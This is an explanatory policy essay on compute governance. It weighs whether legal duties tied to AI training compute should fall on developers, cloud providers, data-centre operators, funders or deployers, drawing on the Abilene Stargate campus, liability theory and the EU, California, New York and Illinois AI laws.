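# Who Should Bear Compute Governance Duties: Funders, Cloud Providers or Deployers

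## The parties to a large training run and what compute rules ask of them

Compute governance is the regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, used to train and run AI models. A legislature or agency typically sets a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which legal duties begin, such as notifying the government of a new model or finding out who a customer is. The party on whom the law places a duty is the duty-holder. A large AI project has many possible duty-holders, from the company that trains the model to the bank that lent money for the building, and they differ considerably in what they know and control.

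### What the rules measure

Training is the stage in which a developer uses huge amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time ChatGPT replies. Both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

A total and a rate are easy to mix up here, because both use that unit. Training compute is a total, the sum of all the FLOP that go into a model from the start of training to the end. A data centre has a rate, the number of FLOP that its chips can perform each second. Take the campus at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains and runs models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an estimate that the research institute builds from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements,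 gives all eight buildings together a peak rate of 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second. One threshold in circulation for training is 10²⁶ operations. Dividing the total by the rate gives about 49,500 seconds, so the whole campus at full speed would cross the threshold in just under 14 hours. A single building would need about four and a half days. (Real runs are slower. Chips do not sustain their peak rate, and Epoch AI's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarser and quicker than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.)

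A small site can use as much total compute as a large one by running for longer. A rule based on the chips in a building will therefore cover different parties from a rule based on the FLOP used to train a model, however carefully the drafter matches the thresholds.

A threshold on training compute also leaves out most of what a developer does with its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI's earlier work found that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that held in 2025, the final runs took less than a quarter of the company's compute.

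Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but they use compute because it is easier to monitor and control. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives four reasons. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a supplier can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to keep from people. The chips' speeds are known. And very few companies design them, manufacture them or run the data centres that house them. A developer also has to book its chips before it starts, so the arithmetic above (number of chips times speed times days booked) gives a ceiling on the training compute before the run begins, but no calculation that simple exists for what the finished model will be able to do.

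The measure does lose value with time, as Heim and colleagues concede, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Some specialised models need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would sweep in a crowd of harmless ones. (Several of the nineteen people behind the full report worked at OpenAI, which the summary itself offers as a reason for healthy suspicion.)

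### Who does what at Abilene

Abilene is the first working site of Stargate, which OpenAI (2025) calls its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes Stargate as a $500 billion endeavour involving OpenAI, the investment company SoftBank and the cloud provider Oracle (a cloud provider rents computing power to others). According to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data-centre company Crusoe own the Abilene facility, and Stargate has no financial part in it. However, the Associated Press, in WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), lists SoftBank as an investment partner, so it is not entirely clear who holds equity.

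Another company, the energy firm Lancium, owns the land and the electrical infrastructure and leases land to Crusoe, according to the industry directory Baxtel's *Lancium*. A directory is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025), which draws on an interview with Lancium's chief executive and describes the company as providing only land and power.

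Crusoe constructs the buildings. To pay for the first two, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure. In May 2025, Crusoe (2025) put the venture at $15 billion for all eight. Much of that is debt, though sources describe JPMorgan's role differently. TechSpot reports $9.6 billion in loans from the bank, while Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, writes only that JPMorgan Chase "arranged" the construction loans (*Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development*, 2025). The difference could matter to someone drafting compute rules, since a bank that arranges a loan often passes parts of it on to other lenders.

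Crusoe and the lawyers describe the campus as fully leased, long term, to a single large company that they do not name. The Decoder identifies the company as Oracle, which leases the site for 15 years and supplies the hardware. The hardware is the expensive part. Oracle was to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for roughly $40 billion and lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, which cites the Financial Times. Epoch AI also lists Oracle as the chips' owner and OpenAI as their user, but it puts the site's capital cost lower, at $31.2 billion. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Oracle (2025) says in a fact sheet that OpenAI uses its cloud to train and run models like ChatGPT.

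Sources differ on who operates the data centre. Crusoe's 2024 announcement describes the first two buildings as "designed, built, and operated by Crusoe", while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) describes Oracle as operating the facilities as part of its cloud. Both are probably right, with Crusoe running the building, its power and its cooling, and Oracle running the servers inside. Epoch AI also treats Oracle as the chip owner and not the facility operator. But a statute that placed duties on "the data-centre operator" would let each company claim that the other was responsible.

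| Party | Part at Abilene | How it could interrupt a training run | What it can see of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Makes the chips | Decline to sell more | Little, once it has delivered |
| Lancium | Owns land and electrical infrastructure | Cut the power | Electricity use |
| Crusoe | Builds and runs the buildings; part-owner | Cut power or cooling | Electricity use and heat |
| Oracle | Owns the chips; rents out their use | Shut down servers or suspend the customer | Billing and basic hardware data |
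| OpenAI | Trains and runs the models | Stop its own job | Code, data and the model itself |
| Blue Owl, JPMorgan | Equity and loans for the buildings | Refuse further money | Accounts and leases |

Most of the entries on interruption and visibility are inferences from what each company owns and runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the basis for the entry on what Oracle sees, and it describes what cloud providers in general can observe.

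Crusoe can stop the chips in practice. Winter weather early in 2026 disrupted the liquid cooling and forced several buildings offline for days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Oracle called the recent coverage of the site "false and incorrect". But a company that can physically stop a machine may have no legal right to do so. Crusoe's and Oracle's announcements do not cover who may suspend whose service, or on what grounds. A law ordering a cloud provider to cut off a customer would probably also have to protect the provider from breach-of-contract claims.

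### Two meanings of "those who pay"

A proposal to hold "those who pay for the training run" responsible could mean either the developer or an outside funder. The developer pays the compute bill. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. An outside funder is an investor, lender or grant-giver that supplies money but does not run the training.

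At Abilene, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, Oracle pays rent on the buildings, and the owners of the buildings repay their lenders. JPMorgan, as a lender, is therefore three contracts away from the company doing the training. Its concern is whether the rent will be paid, and some evidence suggests that lenders view these projects this way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI tried to finance its own data centres during 2025 and found that it would pay a heavy premium, whereas lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. A rule that made such a lender responsible for a model's safety would fall on a firm that had checked the credit of a company other than the one training the model.

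Shareholders in the developer are also outside funders, but they are much closer to it than a bank that lends against a data center. Microsoft, for example, holds roughly 27% of OpenAI. A rule that uses only the word "funder" would cover both the shareholder and the bank, and perhaps, on a careless reading, the developer itself.

The chip maker Nvidia is formally a supplier, but it is also an outside funder of projects that buy its chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia is backing certain lease and power payments for a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company, is developing for OpenAI, and guaranteeing the value of parts of the campus if OpenAI defaults. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026) records that Nvidia has also invested in Lancium, the Abilene landowner. Nvidia also reportedly put down a $150 million deposit with Crusoe while helping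 to look for a tenant for further buildings at Abilene.

### One company, several roles

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

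The companies that train the leading models form a different list, with some overlap. Epoch AI measures their chip fleets in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Abilene data center has a capacity of about 1.02 million H100-equivalents with all its buildings running.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
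|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

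The medians add up to about 6.1 million, roughly 30% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world at that date. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI mostly rents it long-term, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a cloud provider that had to refuse it service would be interrupting a multi-year contract.

Google designs chips, owns the largest fleet, trains its own models on part of it and rents another part to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Google and Anthropic also both rent capacity in data centres that SpaceX built for its own models. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, is one of its cloud providers (once the only one) and has its own AI division. It is also taking two new buildings from Crusoe next door to OpenAI's at Abilene. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud providers to supply its own customers, so a customer's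 cloud provider may itself be a cloud customer. OpenAI has invested $500 million in SB Energy, and so will hold a stake in the company that is to build and operate its campus in Milam County, Texas.

Deployers, the organisations that put a trained model to use, also overlap with the other parties. OpenAI deploys its own models through ChatGPT. The big clouds offer customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a cloud provider may supply the chips for training a model and later help sell it. A hospital or bank that builds a service on that model is also a deployer, but has no part in the chain at Abilene.

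Drafters should attach duties to what a company does in a given transaction, because the same "cloud company" can play different roles. A duty to check customers' identities has no effect when Google's data centres serve Google's own researchers. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal, and they count companies that supply only themselves as compute providers. Duties based on ownership need similar care. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally and warns that the legal owner may be a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one asset. A security duty on "the owner of the chips" might therefore fall on an entity with no staff.

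### Five kinds of duty

Compute rules require, or might require, five kinds of act from these parties. To *report* is to tell an authority something, such as that a training run will pass a threshold, and to keep the records needed for the report. To *check* is to establish facts about somebody else, usually through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a seller finds out who the customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it is doing. To *secure* is to protect chips, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and sabotage. To *refuse service* is to withhold chips, computing time, money or access to a model. To *compensate* is to pay for harm after it has happened.

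The first four duties correspond closely to the work that Heim, Fist and colleagues propose for cloud providers. They observe that other industries already carry such duties. Airlines, for example, must maintain a security plan, keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and turn some of them away. Their scheme doesn't include compensation, which differs from the other four because a party with enough money or insurance can provide it without seeing the workload or being able to shut it down. But compensation may not cover every harm. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues justify acting in advance because some harms from AI could be so large that nobody would be able to pay for them afterwards.

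## How to choose who bears a duty

Choosing who bears a duty should start with a specific harm, such as the theft of the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks. The danger of advanced AI in general is too broad a starting point, because no single act prevents it. Encrypting the weights, limiting which employees can open them, and posting guards at the building would each make the theft harder, but different companies would have to do these things. At Abilene, for example, OpenAI presumably decides which of its employees can open the weights, while Crusoe runs the building.

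Once the drafter has stated the harm and named an act that would prevent it, there are five questions to ask of each party that might perform the act:

1. Can the party perform it?
2. Does it know enough to perform it at the right time?
3. Does it have a reason to?
4. Can it pay if it fails and the harm happens?
5. Can the regulator reach it?

How much each question matters depends on the duty. A party that must compensate victims mainly needs money and a known address, while one that must guard a building needs control of it. The law can also supply some of what a party lacks. A fine can give it a reason to act, a reporting rule can give it information, and compulsory insurance can provide money. But a statute can't easily give a bank control over Oracle's servers, so a party that can't perform the required act is usually ruled out.

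Most of the theory behind these questions comes from work on accidents and fraud. Much of that work is decades old, and it is not about chips.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The question of who can perform the act goes back to the legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi. His book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gave tort law, which decides who must compensate whom for harm, the phrase "cheapest cost avoider". This is the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two barges on course to collide. Only one has to turn, so if both do, one of them has wasted the effort. Ideally, the barge that can turn more easily is the one that turns.

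The cheapest avoider can change when the harm changes slightly. For example, a regulator might want to know about every training run above 10²⁶ operations. The developer planned the run and can report it with almost no effort, whereas the cloud provider would have to estimate the total from its own records. The duty therefore belongs with the developer if the regulator is worried that developers will forget to report. But if a developer hides a run on purpose, its own report is worthless, and the cloud provider's rough estimate may be the easiest way for the regulator to learn about the run.

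Sometimes one party is good at deciding what to do and another is good at doing it. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, look for the party best suited to weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution, and it was Gilles who distinguished that party from the one best suited to act on the answer. Crusoe, for example, could cut the power to a training run within minutes, but it cannot judge whether it should. A sensible rule would let somebody better informed give the order and require Crusoe to carry it out.

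Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that two parties may both take too little care if courts decide after an accident which of them could have avoided it most cheaply and make that party pay. If neither knows what precautions would cost the other, neither can predict whom the court will blame. Each also knows that its own care makes an accident less likely and so protects the other from liability too. Each therefore bears the whole cost of its care but gets only part of the benefit. A fine for breaking a set rule avoids this problem, because a party pays for its own breach whether or not an accident follows.

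Their result assumes an ideal regulator, as they admit, and it fits some AI companies better than others. Their typical accident involves strangers who have no time to talk. OpenAI and Oracle have a long contract and lawyers, so they can settle between themselves who does what. A developer and the thousands of small deployers that build on its model are more like strangers, so a statute that names the duty-holder in advance should help more in their case.

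Looking for a single cheapest avoider also makes sense only when one party's care can replace the other's. Two companies that check the same customer's passport are duplicating work. But a thief who can't get past the guards may still get in through the network, so a rule on protecting the weights should bind both the building's operator and the developer, since neither can protect them alone.

### Whether a supplier can stop a customer

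Many proposals for compute rules rely on a party that does nothing dangerous itself but supplies someone who might. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He lists third parties the law might hold responsible, including accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work.

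Giving a duty to a gatekeeper works only if the gatekeeper can notice the misconduct. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues, a cloud provider can probably tell large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute a customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't currently verify what data was used in training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A cloud provider could therefore be decent at catching unreported training runs, but poor at catching bad testing of a run that the developer did report.

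The customer must also be unable to switch easily to another supplier. A start-up that needs a few hundred chips can find one quickly. OpenAI can't replace the Abilene data center that way, and a duty on the five American companies that own most AI compute would leave a very large customer with few alternatives in the United States. It could still look abroad. Heim, Fist and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Money is probably easier to replace than chips, which makes a lender a weaker gatekeeper than a cloud provider even when both are willing to act.

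The gatekeeper's own interest also matters, because a cloud provider loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away. Kraakman notes that gatekeeper liability raises the same problems of practicality and cost as any other enforcement device. If a provider expects $100 million in profit from a contract, and there is a one in ten chance that the regulator will find out it ignored a violation, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make refusing the better choice. A fine that large would also discourage the provider from serving customers who have only filled in a form badly. Lawmakers can use a smaller fine if they make detection more likely, for instance by requiring the provider to keep records that an inspector can check.

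A supplier can also help a regulator without refusing to supply anyone. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between three parties: a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary between them that may interpret the rules, monitor the target or enforce compliance. Regulators use intermediaries because intermediaries have things regulators lack or could only get at greater cost. The article groups these into operational capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy.

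A cloud provider has excellent access and considerable expertise, but it is much less independent, since its customers pay it and it may own part of a customer, as Microsoft does of OpenAI. Abbott and colleagues warn that an intermediary may become too responsive to a target that pays for its services, especially if the target can switch to a more lenient intermediary. One of their examples is the credit rating agencies. Regulators relied on the agencies' ratings to set bank capital requirements, and many people blamed the agencies for favouring private interests before the financial crisis. Another example is a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors certified shortly before its fatal fire in 2012.

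Intermediaries may also influence the rules. Abbott and colleagues report that inspection firms prefer document audits to field audits, which cost more, and press regulators for rules they can check on paper. Cloud providers would have the same reason to prefer sending a questionnaire to examining what a customer is running.

The opposite danger is giving a supplier too much power. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, examines laws that require firms to reserve a right to inspect third parties and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. He thinks this is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed version creates "unaccountable authority". Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, also ask who would verify compute use, why anyone should trust the verifier, and how the verifier would keep the information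 secure. Google, for example, would be an awkward choice to examine the plans of its competitor Anthropic in detail.

The safest role for a cloud provider is therefore to report facts that an inspector can check later, such as how many operations a customer used last month. The provider is badly equipped to judge whether a customer's model is safe, and may have a commercial reason to get that judgement wrong. Heim, Fist and colleagues likewise present their scheme as a complement to rules on developers.

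### When the developer cannot pay

Making a developer liable for any harm and leaving the details to its judgement may not be enough, even though it can usually perform most of the acts that matter and knows more about its model than anyone else. The developer may be judgment proof, meaning that it can't pay all that it legally owes. One example in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the utility can't lose more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that it shouldn't build, and then spend too little on making it safe.

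Suppose a developer has $200 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. For $20 million, the developer could take a precaution, such as longer testing, that halves the chance to 0.5%. Each party's expected cost is the chance of harm multiplied by the amount that party stands to lose.

| Expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
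|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Payment by the developer | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Payment by a richer party liable for the rest | $98 million | $49 million | $49 million |

The precaution costs $20 million and would save society $50 million, but it would save the developer only about $1 million, so the developer declines. (The exact saving is $1.1 million, because a developer that has spent $20 million has only $180 million left to lose. Shavell addresses this in a footnote.) The developer would need about $4 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

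The form of liability also matters. The table assumes strict liability, under which the developer owes compensation for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing, so spending $20 million on the precaution would remove the whole expected payment of $2 million instead of half of it. The precaution would still cost this developer more than it saves, but the assets at which it becomes worthwhile fall from $4 billion to $2 billion. Shavell likewise concludes, in general terms, that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does.

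The developer also has too much reason to start the project. Even with the precaution, the project costs society $70 million: $20 million for the precaution and $50 million in remaining expected harm. It should go ahead only if it is worth more than that. But the developer faces an expected payment of only $2 million, so it will go ahead even if the project is worth $3 million.

One remedy is to extend liability to a richer party. If a wealthy cloud provider has to pay whatever the developer can't, it can expect to pay $98 million without the precaution and $49 million with it. The provider will insist on the precaution or pay for it, since spending $20 million saves it $49 million. Shavell adds that extending liability reduces risk only to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the injurer's behavior. A bank that financed the building has assets, but probably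 can't make the developer test its model for longer.

Which company the law names matters here because the developer can pay at most $200 million. The cloud provider could write a clause into its contract making the developer reimburse it, but the provider would still carry nearly all of the risk. If both companies could pay in full, such a clause would make the law's choice unimportant.

One drawback of shared liability is excess caution. A further round of testing might also cost the developer $20 million but lower the chance of disaster by only another 0.1 percentage points. That would save society $10 million, so the testing isn't worth doing. But it would save the provider $9.8 million and the developer would pay for it, so the provider will demand it unless the developer can negotiate a lower price in return.

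The other drawback is that harmless customers lose their service. Suppose ten small developers look identical to the provider, but one carries the 1% risk and the other nine carry none. The provider's expected liability for the group is $98 million, or $9.8 million each. If it earns $5 million on each contract, it does best by refusing all ten, including the nine harmless ones. But if a $1 million check on each developer would identify the dangerous one, the provider could spend $10 million on checks, keep the other nine and finish with $35 million. A liable party that can't tell its customers apart will mostly refuse them, so a drafter who wants to share liability should first find out whether a cheap and accurate check exists.

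There are alternatives that leave the cloud provider out of it:

- *Compulsory insurance.* A fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it (if the risk is annual), so the developer would take the precaution. This depends on the insurer being able to see the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and Shavell's model predicts that a fully insured developer will take no care at all. He contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can verify cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may not be able to judge. Safety testing of an AI model is probably closer to the training of operators.
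- *Minimum assets.* The law could allow only companies with, say, $10 billion to train such models. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that requirements like this may undesirably shut out parties with few assets. The developer in the example could afford the $50 million in expected harm, but a minimum of $10 billion would exclude it anyway.
- *Direct regulation.* A regulator could simply order the precaution. This works if the regulator knows which precaution to order. The developer would still face an expected cost of only $21 million, against $70 million for society, so too many projects would go ahead.

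Shavell also considers criminal penalties, which may deter people who have little money to lose but are expensive for society to impose. Because each remedy is imperfect, he suggests that a combination would probably be best. For a small developer, the example supports a direct order to take the precaution, backed by insurance or by a richer party that can verify that the precaution was taken. A developer that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute has much more to lose. But a large enough disaster would still exceed its assets, and the company could put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

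### Who is within reach

A company that can afford to pay for harm it caused may still avoid paying because nobody can identify it as the cause or bring it to court. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating these "disappearing defendants" from judgment-proof ones, which have too little money to pay. They point out that earlier writers treated the two as the same.

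The effect on incentives is similar. Suppose the developer in the example has the full $10 billion but only a one in ten chance of having to pay. Its expected payment is $10 million and the precaution would save it $5 million, so it again declines to take the precaution. The remedy is different, because more assets would make no difference if the regulator can't find or sue the developer. The regulator needs leverage over the company, such as property in the country, a licence it could lose, or a local supplier it can't do without.

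Cloud providers and data-centre operators have large buildings that stay where they are, which is a strong argument for placing duties on them. A foreign developer may have nothing in the country except a contract for computing time, and its own government is far from certain to help. France's AI Commission objected that President Biden's 2023 order on AI reinforced American dominance, according to Bernabei and colleagues, who expect newer AI states to be reluctant to join a US-led regime.

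Domestic companies can also resist. In 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand for access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the FBI paid a private firm to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, which left open whether Apple had to comply. Lawmakers who want a cloud provider to hand over customer records or install monitoring software should write that power explicitly into the statute.

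### The parties against the tests

The table below applies the five questions to the act that each party is best placed to perform. The answers are a first judgement, based on the theories above and on the companies' roles at Abilene, and may need revising in light of evidence about how each party behaves. The drafter should normally rule out a party that fails under "Can perform it". If a party fails in another column, the drafter should ask whether a fine, a reporting rule, insurance or a licence could fix the problem.

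| Party | Most useful act | Can perform it | Knows enough | Has a reason to | Can pay | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model, protect its weights, report the run | Yes | Yes, more than any other party | Partly; delay costs it money | Large firms for most harms; start-ups often not | At home, yes; abroad, often not |
| Shareholder in the developer | Attach conditions to new money | Partly; depends on its stake and on other investors | Some | To protect its stake | Often | Usually |
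| Lender against the building | Refuse the loan | Weakly; other lenders exist | Little beyond accounts and leases | Mainly to secure repayment | Often | Usually |
| Cloud provider | Check customers, measure compute, suspend service | Yes, if contract or statute allows | Size and type of workload; little about safety | Weak; the customer pays it | Large firms, usually | Yes, where its data centres are |
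| Data-centre operator | Guard the building, cut power on instruction | Yes | Enough to guard; too little to decide on a shutdown | To guard, yes; to cut power, no | Varies; may own a single asset | Yes |
| Deployer | Limit users, watch for misuse, withdraw the service | Yes, for its own service | Its own users; little about training | Partly; its reputation is at stake | Varies widely | Usually, where it has customers |

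## Duties on the developer that buys the compute

Four laws place duties on developers because of the compute they use: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The EU and California laws already apply. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases in its duties over 2027 and 2028.

### How the four laws define the developer

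The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Every provider's duties include keeping technical documentation and explaining the model to businesses that build on it. Heavier duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it.

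The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the provider should estimate its training compute before the main training run begins, so the Commission can learn about a model before it is trained. The estimate can be based on the number of chips, their peak speed and the time booked, adjusted for the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice.

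California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner.

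Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks and how it secures unreleased weights.

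IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text of New York's RAISE Act cut back the developer's duties in the original bill after pressure from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes most of its definitions from SB 53 and requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

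Illinois's governor signed a third version on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first to require a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as using the same core template.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
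| Applies from | August 2025 for new models | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement 2027; framework and audit 2028 |
| Compute trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Notice of a large training run | Within two weeks of knowing | None | None | None |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
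| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Congress could still override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override them up to late November 2026 were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also use 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. It originally barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties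 on developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors announced on 19 November that stricter state laws would survive, but had not released the full text.

### What the state laws leave out

None of the three states requires a developer to announce a training run. New York and Illinois require a large developer to disclose its existence, office locations and owners, but the disclosure statement doesn't have to include any particular model or how much compute it took. The regulator may first hear about a model when the developer publishes its report, at or shortly before release.

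The United States briefly had a federal duty of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The duty also covered companies that only intended to develop such a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal statute has replaced the duty.

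The penalties have a larger gap, because in all three state acts the main civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model and conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these acts.

California's fines are small for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe the EU up to $600 million, but would owe California at most $1 million per violation. If the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering a violation, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which is probably less than the cost of writing a serious safety framework. The developer also has a reason to promise less in its framework, because it chooses what goes in and California can fine it for breaking its own promises.

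### Operations, dollars and revenue

Legislators have tried using training operations, spending on compute, and company revenue to decide which developers to cover. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. The first version of RAISE, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the same two tests and added a lower cost threshold of $5 million for models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

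The five invented developers below show how the measures differ. Suppose an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million.

| Developer | Training compute | Compute cost | Revenue | Over 10²⁶? | Over $100 million in compute? | Over $500 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
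| Established AI company | 3 × 10²⁶ | $417 million | $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors and no sales | 2 × 10²⁶ | $278 million | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI company renting at half the price | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $83 million | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small, very efficient developer | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million | $50 million | No | No | No |
| Retail chain trying out AI | 10²³ | $139,000 | $50 billion | No | No | Yes |

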